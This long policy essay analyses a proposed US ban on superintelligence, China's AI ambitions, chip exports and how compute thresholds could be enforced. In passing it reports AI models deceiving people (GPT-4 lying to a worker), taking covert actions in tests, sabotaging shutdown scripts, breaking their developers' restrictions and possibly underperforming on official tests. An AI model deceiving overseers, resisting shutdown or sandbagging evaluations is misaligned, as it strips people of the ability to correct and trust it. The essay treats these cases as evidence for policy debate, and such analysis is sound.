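Some Chinese executives say they are aiming for AGI or superintelligence. Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence is the clearest case. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI and that it was held back by the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

The Chinese government's plans are mostly about things other than superintelligence. In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets, including the use of AI devices and agents across more than 90% of the economy by 2030. Beijing's city government adopted measures in 2023 to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators render as either "AGI" or "general-purpose AI", so "AGI"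 in an English version may only mean general-purpose AI. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that the State Council has also ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committee sees this as a plan to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. If the committee is right, the plan is a serious threat to American companies, but it is a plan to win customers and has little to do with superintelligence.

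Chinese AI also attracts far less private investment. Investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in a year, according to Caixin Global's report on Stanford's index. The previous edition found $109 billion for the United States in 2024 and only $9 billion for China. These totals leave out the state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing that the House committees found supporting Chinese developers, so the true difference is smaller. Still, a government determined to reach superintelligence first would probably not let its best labs be outspent so heavily.

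China also regulates AI more than the United States does. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public have had to register them and pass a security assessment. Most of these rules protect the Communist Party's control of information and would do little to contain a superintelligence. But they show that Beijing is willing to slow its companies for its own reasons, which weakens the claim that it would never accept a limit.

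Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing for superintelligence, and cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people connected with the United States created almost all of that story. The most explicit official call for a race that Rendall and colleagues cite came from a US congressional commission, which in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. One recent sign that China may be racing is that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Open publication by China's leading labs is among the best evidence that it is not racing, and that evidence would disappear if the labs became secretive.

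### Beijing's response to Amodei

Beijing objected to the AI slowdown plan in Amodei's September essay. Amodei wanted the United States not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smugglers and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only damage global governance of AI.

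The state-run *Global Times* developed the argument through interviews. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said that Amodei was trying to slow China down while admitting he would eventually need its cooperation. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua argued that each American company wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. Ma was too cynical, since OpenAI had paused some of its training that same month. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang of Fudan University argued, more carefully, that governance should not become a way to lock in an existing advantage.

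Xiang and Xin have a point. Chen notes that Amodei wanted democratic countries to slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead. No government that was behind would welcome such a plan, whatever it thought about the danger. Beijing's hostility is therefore good evidence that China would reject terms that keep it in second place, but not that it would reject equal terms. China would find a capability ceiling that applied to everyone much more attractive than pacing, because its labs could catch up with American ones before both had to stop. American officials who want dominance would dislike a ceiling for the same reason.

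Chinese officials have sometimes sounded more willing to talk. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in January 2025 that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence if the brakes don't work. Andrew Yao, China's most honoured computer scientist, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, both signed the Statement on Superintelligence. None of this commits the government to anything, and its usual proposals, such as the Global AI Governance Initiative, are about spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries and giving them a say in the rules.

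In September, with Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington due later that month, an American expert on China called the gap "narrow and fragile" in the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The known result of that month's diplomacy on AI is the hotline for reporting incidents. It is useful because a government that detects a runaway AI agent can warn the other before either mistakes it for an attack. But it doesn't limit what either country may build or let either inspect the other's data centres. It shows that the two governments can agree on a precaution, though one much smaller than a treaty against superintelligence.

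### Selling chips to the rival

Several people who say America must not lose to China also want to sell China the chips it lacks. Trump, who says whoever wins AI wins, announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Sacks argued earlier that year that refusing to sell weaker Nvidia chips would hand the Chinese market to Huawei.

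Jensen Huang makes a similar case. At a trade show in Taipei in May 2025, he called the export controls a failure, saying they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50% and pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He argues that if Chinese developers build on American hardware, the world's AI will continue to run on American technology, and the profits will pay for the next generation of American chips. The gap between the two countries' models narrowed while the controls were in force, which gives his argument some support.

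Amodei draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks chips are the main thing China lacks, and in January 2026 he compared selling them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Liang's complaint about the chip ban supports him, and so does the arithmetic. If controls hold Chinese developers to half the American pace, those developers would need 14 months to close a seven-month gap during an American halt. If new sales raised their pace to three quarters, they would need only about nine. The gap narrowed under the controls, but this does not show that the controls failed, because it might have closed completely without them.

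Like Huang, Amodei has money at stake because Anthropic competes with the Chinese models that would run on the chips, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out to the *Global Times*.

Smuggling has weakened the controls. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that dealt in at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors. Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believes people are smuggling computers that contain Nvidia's chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He said that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules, and a Justice Department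 official said that it had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

Huang's position is consistent if the race is for customers. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the United States could be losing that race to cheaper, open models even while its own are the most capable. But opposing a ban because China might build superintelligence first assumes that the race is for capability, and selling chips to China helps China in that race. It is therefore inconsistent to tell Congress both that a year's delay would be a national disaster and that China should have more of the hardware that would let it take advantage of the delay.

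### The objection against each kind of restriction

The China objection is strong against a permanent ban that binds only Americans. Even if chip controls and the lack of new American models to copy slowed Chinese developers to a quarter of the American pace, they would close a seven-month gap in a little over two years. Doubts that China intends to build superintelligence make the danger less urgent, but they are a poor basis for a permanent law because Beijing could change its plans at any time.

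The size of China's lag hardly matters to the case against a mutual ban, since both countries would stop at the same limit. Opponents would instead have to argue that Beijing would refuse to sign or would cheat. There is little evidence that it would refuse. The plan it rejected in September was designed to keep China behind, and no one has publicly offered it a ban on equal terms. Cheating is a more serious worry, because smugglers have moved large numbers of chips past the existing controls, and inspectors would have to find such chips before they could verify any limit on their use.

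Whether American labs can slow down without losing their lead is harder to judge, because it depends on how fast Chinese developers advance. If China keeps up the full American pace, slowing down gains seven months of delay in total, however the labs spread it out, and Amodei wants "an extra year or two". At half speed, American labs would need two years to gain one year of delay, and they would still be ahead at the end only if Chinese developers had advanced at less than about 79% of the normal American pace. For two years of delay, that figure would have to be below about 65%. Effective chip controls might slow China that much, which is why Amodei's plan includes them and why Trump's chip sales undermine it. But Beijing objected most to those controls, so enforcing them could make it harder for Washington to reach the agreement needed for any longer delay.

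## What the text of the Sanders–Casar bill would cover

Critics doubt that any national or international ban could define superintelligence without also outlawing AI that people already use. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence left this problem to legislators. Sanders and Casar had to address it in their bill, S. 5493 in the Senate.

### From the summary to the bill

The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September with two documents that set different standards. The summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release from Sanders' office described systems that "surpass human intelligence".

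The definition of superintelligence in the bill introduced on 23 September is closer to the one in the press release. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system counts as superintelligence if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also uses "exceeds", without "match". A system that falls short of this standard still counts if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

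| | Documents of 3 September | Bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Matches or exceeds humans (summary); surpasses them (press release) | Exceeds humans in most domains or tasks |
| Danger | Could disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Warning signs | Dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands | Six "precursor" traits, any one of which is enough |
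| Pause | "Advanced" AI, with no threshold | Systems trained with at least 10^25 operations |
| Regulator | A cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers | A Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would charter companies |

The compute threshold is low by current standards. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40% of their theoretical speed, would perform 10^25 operations in about a month. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about twice that many operations to train GPT-4, and by mid-2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 models above the threshold. The pause would stop developers from training another GPT-4, which the 2023 open letter would have allowed. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. This is true, since specialised programs like the one in the Swedish mammography trial almost certainly need far less computation.

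Stan reports that the pause would begin at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who disliked the pause would have a reason to fill them quickly and write weak rules. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

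People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years in some cases. The sponsors' summary compares this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It also includes a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which usually means forced dissolution. The department would also have to work with the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The American pause would take effect without those agreements, and Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry had criticised this.

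### Matching humans or exceeding them

The change from "match or exceed" to "exceed" matters because the summary's wording also covers AGI, while the introduced wording covers only systems that do better than people. Axios noted that OpenAI released Astra on the day the sponsors announced their bill. If Astra was AGI, as Greg Brockman suggested it might be, the summary's definition would have made it illegal immediately.

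The new wording still doesn't specify which people an AI must outperform or by how much, though the sponsors could settle this with one clause. The Statement on Superintelligence is more demanding on both points, since it refers to AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. If "human" in the bill means an average adult, the leading chatbots may already be superintelligent, because few adults could match them in written tests of law, medicine, programming and foreign languages. If it means the best specialist in each field, a model would have to beat the best specialists in most fields at once, which is far more than Brockman suggested for Astra.

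Gary Marcus raised a related problem on 3 September, before the full text was available, calling the proposal "naive about the complexities in benchmarking". He did not elaborate, but suppose the department listed 100 domains and a model beat people in 50 of them, including programming. Its developer could sell the model, but if the department then divided programming into three domains, the same model might become illegal. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the official tests. The disagreements over how far China is behind show how much results depend on the choice of tests, even when they carry no criminal penalties.

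Marcus also thought the bill would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". He may have meant that a government controlling the tests could fail a critic's model and pass a friend's. The same danger exists wherever officials license a product, and legislators usually address it by requiring published standards and letting companies appeal in court.

Marcus and Del Schlangen both object that the bill targets hypothetical harm. Marcus wants more attention to current risks, and Schlangen, writing in Reason, complains that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is not a defect in itself, since governments also restrict explosives and dangerous viruses because of what they could do. But inspectors have no test for the ability to disempower humanity comparable to the chemical tests that identify dynamite.

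### Six precursor traits

The part of the bill with the widest reach concerns what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Reason, these are characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and a company could not use such a system internally either. Reason and Roll Call between them describe five:

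- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- circumventing restrictions to hack into computers
- helping with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which Sanders' office named in its press release among the abilities to be banned.

If the six traits are only examples, the phrase "could lead to" is very loose, because a better memory or a cheaper way to train models could lead to superintelligence. American courts may refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that named several crimes, including burglary and arson, and then added any other conduct with "a serious potential risk" of injury. The comparison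 is imperfect because judges applying that law had to imagine a typical version of each crime, while judges applying this bill could examine a real system. The sponsors could avoid the problem by making the list of traits complete.

The ban on possession would affect people who have never trained a model. A hobbyist who downloaded a Chinese model that can write complete software exploits would possess a system with one of the listed traits.

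### Astra and the six traits

Astra is a suitable test case because OpenAI sells it to the public and has updated it since September. Most of the relevant published tests used older OpenAI models, but Astra is more capable and probably has whatever abilities they had. Each trait can be read narrowly or broadly, and whether Astra has it often depends on the reading.

| Trait | Narrow reading, and whether Astra fits | Broad reading, and whether Astra fits |
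|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Can run the whole process: unproven | Can do part of it: yes |
| Hacking | Will do it despite its safeguards: unclear | Could do it without them: almost certainly |
| Weapons design | Lets a novice build a weapon: unproven | Gives useful help: probably |
| Deceiving humans | Tends to deceive the people in charge: depends on the rate allowed | Is able to deceive: yes |
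| Modifying its own functions | Changes its trained parameters: not in ordinary use | Rewrites its instructions or tools: yes |
| Subverting shutdown | Resists in practice: depends on the rate allowed | Is able to resist: probably |

The evidence on research is suggestive. Astra supplied the main ideas for November's faster network algorithm, but that was not AI research. The best measurement of AI research comes from a different company, Anthropic. Reason cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. Schlangen concedes that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. He thinks the word "automate" makes that debate unnecessary, because the sponsors wrote that today's models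 "can automate research to build smarter AI".

His conclusion is too hasty, because the bill's wording is ambiguous. The trait is a capacity to automate "the process" of AI research and development. A judge could take that to mean the whole process, from the first idea to the finished model, in which case a model that writes code for human researchers would be legal. If automating any part were enough, nearly every good coding assistant would be illegal, because much of AI research consists of programming.

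It is harder to dispute that existing models can hack. GPT-5.5, an older public model, already managed some of the browser exploits in CAISI's tests. OpenAI trains its public models to refuse many such requests, which raises the question of whether a system has a trait that its safeguards suppress. The sponsors' summary includes systems that someone could easily modify to become superintelligent, which suggests that the sponsors would give little weight to safeguards.

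OpenAI began treating its strongest models as a high biological and chemical weapons risk in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It called this a precaution, writing that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. If "uplift" means any assistance useful to a weapons designer, it includes the help a chemistry textbook gives. A workable law would have to define uplift as help that people could not easily get elsewhere, and set a limit on how much is allowed.

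Deceiving humans is the hardest trait to defend as described. In tests OpenAI published in March 2023, GPT-4 told a freelance worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. If the ability to deceive is enough, the bill would ban GPT-4, and probably any chatbot that can write dialogue for a liar. A tendency to deceive is a better target, and researchers can measure it. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, found that OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of test scenarios and that special training cut the figure to 0.4%. A regulator could set a maximum rate, though a model that can detect testing might deceive less often in tests than elsewhere.

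The same distinction between ability and tendency applies to resisting shutdown. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests dangerous AI behaviour, instructed o3 to allow a script to turn it off, and o3 sabotaged the script in seven runs out of 100. Any agent that can edit files on the computer it runs on may be able to sabotage such a script.

A model does not normally change its trained parameters while it works for a customer, but an agent can save notes that alter its later behaviour, rewrite its own instructions and build itself new tools. Whether this counts as modifying its own "functions" depends on how that word is defined, and both programmers and lawyers would disagree among themselves about the definition.

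Since one trait is enough, Astra would be legal only if courts read all six narrowly and then found that the model fit none of them. Schlangen is therefore probably right that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. This seems intentional, since the sponsors gave AI's present abilities as their reason for acting. Their press release describes agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions. Some employees of AI companies share the sponsors' alarm. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, according to Cappelletti.

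Sponsors who consider today's strongest models too dangerous would be consistent in banning them. But calling this a ban on superintelligence is misleading, because people who read the title would expect to keep the assistants they have.

### Liability for recklessness

Schlangen's complaint about criminal liability is stronger. Reason reports that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Anyone who trains a frontier model knows it may turn out to have one of the six traits, so a prosecutor could call almost any such project reckless.

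The sponsors had reason to include recklessness. If prosecutors had to prove that a company intended to build a dangerous system, a company that never looked for danger would escape prosecution, and the accidents of 2026 would have gone unpunished. But a long sentence for recklessness is tolerable only when people can tell what they are risking, as a driver going twice the speed limit can because he knows the limit.

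Requiring proof of knowledge would help. *McFadden v. United States* (2015) concerned a law against drugs "substantially similar" to banned ones. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the dealer knew the drug was illegal or knew the features that made it so, and observed that such requirements reduce worries about vagueness. Congress could likewise reserve prison for people who knowingly build or keep a prohibited system, and fine companies that are merely reckless. It could also protect a lab that tested a new model promptly, reported a forbidden trait and stopped using the model. Without such protection, the bill would give labs a reason not to test for forbidden traits.

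### Narrower ways to draft a ban

The current draft is unlikely to become law. Cappelletti gave it little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The sponsors will then have to introduce a new version, which will have a better chance because Democrats will control both chambers.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has answered the definition objection by comparing the ban with child labour laws, which people demanded before anyone had defined their terms. This is a good reply to critics of the Statement, because a public appeal does not need the precision of a statute, but a bill that would send people to prison does. Legislators eventually made child labour laws workable by specifying ages, hours and dangerous jobs. Age is a crude measure of maturity, but it can be checked against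 a birth certificate, and there is no equally reliable way to establish how intelligent a model is.

The amount of computation used in training comes closest. A company knows the figure in advance, so it can tell whether the law applies before it begins. But better methods let developers build a stronger model with the same amount of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* presents a draft treaty that relies on limits to the scale of training, and acknowledges that new development methods could make the treaty less effective. A threshold would have to fall over time to account for better methods, and would then cover more and more harmless models. It works better for choosing which models to examine than for defining what to forbid.

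Congress could also require a system to have several traits together before it counts as superintelligent. An earlier Senate bill, which would have the government evaluate advanced AI without banning it, describes superintelligence this way. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists three markers, which are operating autonomously for long periods, matching or exceeding human cognition across most domains, and potentially modifying itself to escape human control. If a system must have all three, a chatbot that can lie and a coding assistant that cannot escape control are both legal. Replacing "any one of" with "all of" would narrow the Sanders–Casar bill more than any other change of comparable length. It would also leave a gap, because a system with only one trait, such as great skill at designing viruses, could still kill millions of people. A separate law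 on dangerous abilities could cover that system without calling it superintelligent.

Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder of the institute, has suggested wording that avoids the term. Under the version Marcus quotes, developers could keep building narrow tools, as well as systems well below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. They could build systems of "greater combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy" only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control them. Marcus prefers this to the bill because a company could get permission by meeting a standard, without waiting for Congress to repeal a permanent ban.

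Aguirre's version is easier to define because a regulator can compare a new model with existing ones without deciding what superintelligence is. But the proof it requires is harder, because "high assurance" could mean almost anything and nobody yet knows how to provide it for a system much more capable than its overseers. Dean Ball's question about the Statement also applies, since researchers might need to build the system to learn how to control it. Aguirre's rule would also affect frontier models immediately, so it would restrict more than superintelligence.

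In a podcast interview released on 11 November, Casar described his own alternative, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. Reason reports that he thinks it might attract Republican support. It would ban a process, which inspectors could find in a lab's records, instead of a level of intelligence. But when the interviewer asked how it would work, Casar referred to the existing bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. Engineers already use AI to write and test code for the next model, so a skinny bill would have to state where assistance ends and self-improvement begins. It could draw the line where the AI builds on a change that no person has reviewed.

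Amodei's proposed speed limit on self-improvement avoids the need for a sharp boundary because labs could use AI in research as long as progress stayed below a certain pace. Regulators would need to agree on a measure of progress, and METR's estimate for Anthropic's models suggests they could find a rough one, at least for well-specified tasks. But a speed limit would only delay superintelligence, so supporters of a ban would also need a ceiling on AI's abilities. If the limit let AI double in ability every year, AI would be about a thousand times more capable after ten years, by whatever measure regulators chose.

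These drafts are all imprecise, but laws with imprecise terms often work when a regulator publishes detailed standards and courts can review them. The definition objection succeeds against the precursor clause as Reason and Roll Call describe it, and against "match or exceed", which the sponsors have apparently dropped, but it does not rule out every possible ban. A law could use a compute threshold to decide which models regulators examine, ban only systems that have several traits together, exempt bounded tools, and reserve prison for people who knew what they were building. Astra would probably be legal under such a law, depending on where regulators set the standards.

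However the bill is worded, regulators cannot test a superintelligence that nobody is allowed to build, so the law has to stop developers while their models are still weaker than that. It would therefore block some models that would have been useful and safe, and more of them if the tests are poor. Legislators can set the limit closer to superintelligence, but that leaves less protection against a model that turns out to be more capable than its developers expected. They have to weigh the loss of useful, safe models and the harm from delay against the danger of superintelligence.

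## Enforcement, concentrated power and past prohibitions

A law binds only the country that passes it, so a lasting ban would have to cover every country able to build superintelligence. Someone would also have to find and stop the people who ignored it. Dean Ball argues that whoever did this might be more dangerous than the technology.

### Ball's argument

Ball first made the argument in October 2025, in response to the Statement on Superintelligence. He developed it a month later in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), a debate hosted by Liron Shapira. The argument has five steps.

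1. A prohibition that lasts until scientists agree superintelligence is safe will fail if any capable country ignores it, so it has to be worldwide.
2. A worldwide prohibition needs a body that can watch and stop advanced computing everywhere.
3. Scientists cannot establish by theory alone that a superintelligence is safe. They have to build it, or large parts of it, and test it in confinement.
4. The body must therefore let some group build what everyone else may not. That group would have a monopoly, perhaps as "a global governmental cartel".
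5. An organisation that polices the world's computers and also has sole access to superintelligence could be worse than the danger that led governments to create it.

Ball said he would not have spoken out against a permanent ban, even though it would also need worldwide policing. He objects in particular to the condition for lifting the proposed ban, because someone would have to build the forbidden system to meet it.

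The best-known draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives this worry some support. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, wrote it. Its possible conditions for ending the halt include years of success in alignment research and a "globally-monitored AI development project". Such a project is close to what Ball fears, although MIRI would start it only after the halt had achieved its purpose.

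According to Mowshowitz, Sriram Krishnan endorsed Ball's argument even though Krishnan does not expect AGI soon. If Krishnan is right about timing, a body that enforced the Statement would have almost nothing to forbid for years. It would still have to monitor data centres, so he could reasonably object to the surveillance, but not to the loss of useful AI.

### The replies and Ball's alternative

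Scott Alexander replied that people can declare their opposition to something before anyone has designed a policy, and that enforcement need not take the form Ball assumed. He also asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing. The answer depends on both the dangers of enforcement and how likely a catastrophe is without it. Ball told Tegmark that he thinks such catastrophes are possible but less likely than Tegmark believes, so their disagreement about power is partly about risk.

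Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised that Ball preferred "never" to "not until it is safe". He had assumed that the sponsors added the condition as a compromise to win over people like Ball.

Another participant, Simeon, pointed out that governments routinely ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. This is true of products such as medicines, because a country can keep out a bad drug that its neighbours sell, but it could not keep out a superintelligence that had escaped its developers' control. Simeon also thought that developers could prove a superintelligence safe before building it, which would remove the need for a licensed monopoly. Mowshowitz supports the Statement but doubts that anyone can prove this, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

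Tegmark proposed that companies present evidence to independent experts, as drug makers do. He said that a company must calculate a meltdown risk below one in 10,000 years before it may build a nuclear reactor. But engineers can make that calculation because they understand how reactors fail, and nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Ball replied that aviation regulators check things like the chemistry of a turbine blade and do not ask for proof that a plane will never crash. He also predicted that every group threatened by AI would try to use the new regulator, for example by demanding that models cause no job losses. That is a serious objection to a regulator with a broad mandate, but an agency that only counted chips and measured training runs would be much less useful to such groups.

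Ball's own plan is mostly to respond to harm as it appears. Courts would hold companies liable, industry would develop standards from experience, and governments would later write those standards into law. He expected this to take a decade or more, and when Tegmark asked whether it might come after superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, reports that Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90% and prefers layered technical defences and private governance to heavy regulation.

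Some of those defences would work with or without a ban. Ball worked on rules requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen orders for dangerous pathogens, which would help because even a terrorist with an excellent AI adviser needs the DNA. The plan is much weaker against an AI that its own developers cannot control. Ball conceded that liability cannot cover damage larger than a company's assets. He relied instead on the labs' judgement, saying he didn't think they would release a model that might overthrow the US government. But an AI can do harm before it is released. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems while a program was still grading their work.

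### What inspectors could detect

Every plan for enforcement starts with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and only a few companies can make them. Inspectors can multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time to get the number of operations in a training run, then compare that number with a compute threshold.

MIRI's proposed treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek used about four times as many operations for its R1 model. People could keep using existing models.

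Governments would register new chips as they left the factory and look for older ones through sales records, electricity use, intelligence gathering, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect people with ordinary computers. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would have to do this in person at first, because methods for checking remotely are at an early stage.

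Ten thousand H100 chips could reach the Sanders–Casar bill's threshold of 10^25 operations in about a month, but they would draw more than 10 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. A thousand H100s could reach the treaty's upper limit in a month on little more than a megawatt, which a factory could plausibly use, while sixteen would take five years to reach the same limit.

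Inspectors would probably find a giant secret data centre but could miss a cluster of a thousand chips. Smugglers may have brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, by the median estimate of the Center for a New American Security, though they sold them to many buyers. A thousand-chip cluster is not very threatening with present methods. OpenAI used about 20 times the treaty's limit to train GPT-4, and nobody thinks GPT-4 was close to superintelligence.

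A country could also break the treaty openly. If it had a million H100s in monitored facilities, it could expel the inspectors and perform 10^27 operations in about a month, which would leave other governments little time to react. MIRI acknowledges this weakness. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the warning to a decade or more, but it would also take away the AI that people use now. The treaty keeps the chips and relies on sanctions and, if those fail, on other governments disrupting the project.

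The treaty is only a proposal, from an organisation that wants governments to adopt it. MIRI believed in November 2025 that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it at once. Rendall and colleagues mention a more hopeful possibility, that advanced AI could help to monitor arms-control agreements.

### How a threshold loses its force

MIRI estimates that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Let R be the number that a dangerous system would need with today's methods, F the legal threshold, and g the yearly gain in efficiency. A developer can build the system legally after

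t = log(R / F) / log g

years. Nobody knows R for superintelligence, so the table uses 10^27 purely as an illustration. It compares the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill's pause with the one in MIRI's treaty.

The lowest rate comes from Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with the methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, training became about 1.9 times as efficient each year. The highest rate is for a hypothetical world in which AI does much of the research.

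| Yearly gain (g) | Bill's threshold (10^25) fails after | Treaty's threshold (10^24) fails after | To keep its force for five years, 10^24 must fall to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 7 years | 11 years | 4 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 4 years | 6 years | 4 × 10^21 |
| 10 | 2 years | 3 years | 10^19 |

The low figure probably understates progress in large models, because many improvements help little in small training runs but much more in big ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). This is mildly reassuring about secret projects, since a small hidden cluster would gain less from new methods than a frontier lab does.

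Progress can also speed up without warning. METR's researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate but takes less than eight months at the new one. A timetable written in 2025 for lowering a regulatory threshold could therefore have been out of date within a year.

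These figures do not show that thresholds now erode seven times faster, because a lab can lower its loss by spending more computation as well as by using it better. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, which would make the jump partly a matter of catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. But a single jump is enough to undermine a threshold. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of normal progress.

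OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting loss itself. Each lab would stop at an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. This limit would account for better algorithms and data, which a compute threshold misses. However, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and had similar losses, though GPT-5.2 was far more capable.

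Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that capability among open models with the same loss still rose about half as fast as at the open frontier. A limit on loss might therefore halve the speed of progress at best, and do less if labs moved all their effort to the later stages of training. Such a limit also works only on models that inspectors know about, so it cannot replace the search for hidden chips.

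MIRI's answer is to restrict research as well. It thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and that governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. But if most of the gains come from data, as Patel and Han's results suggest, a ban on better algorithms would miss the larger source of progress, and a ban on better data would probably apply to many more people.

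Without restrictions on research, governments would have to police ever smaller computers. A high-end gaming card can perform roughly 2.5 × 10^21 operations in a year. If efficiency tripled every year and small computers gained as much as large ones, then about 12 years from now that card could do in a year what takes 10^27 operations today. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and thinks it would be wrong to try.

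Ball's fear therefore becomes more reasonable the longer a ban lasts. A two-year halt would require only a ninefold cut in the threshold, and inspectors could still focus on clusters of a hundred chips or more. A halt of several decades would require governments to control either what scientists study or what people do with their own computers.

### Three earlier prohibitions

Government efforts to keep dangerous technologies out of use have had mixed results. Success depended partly on whether inspectors could define and detect the banned technology, how much it cost to make, and how much people wanted it.

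| Prohibition | Definable? | Visible? | Costly? | Tempting? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
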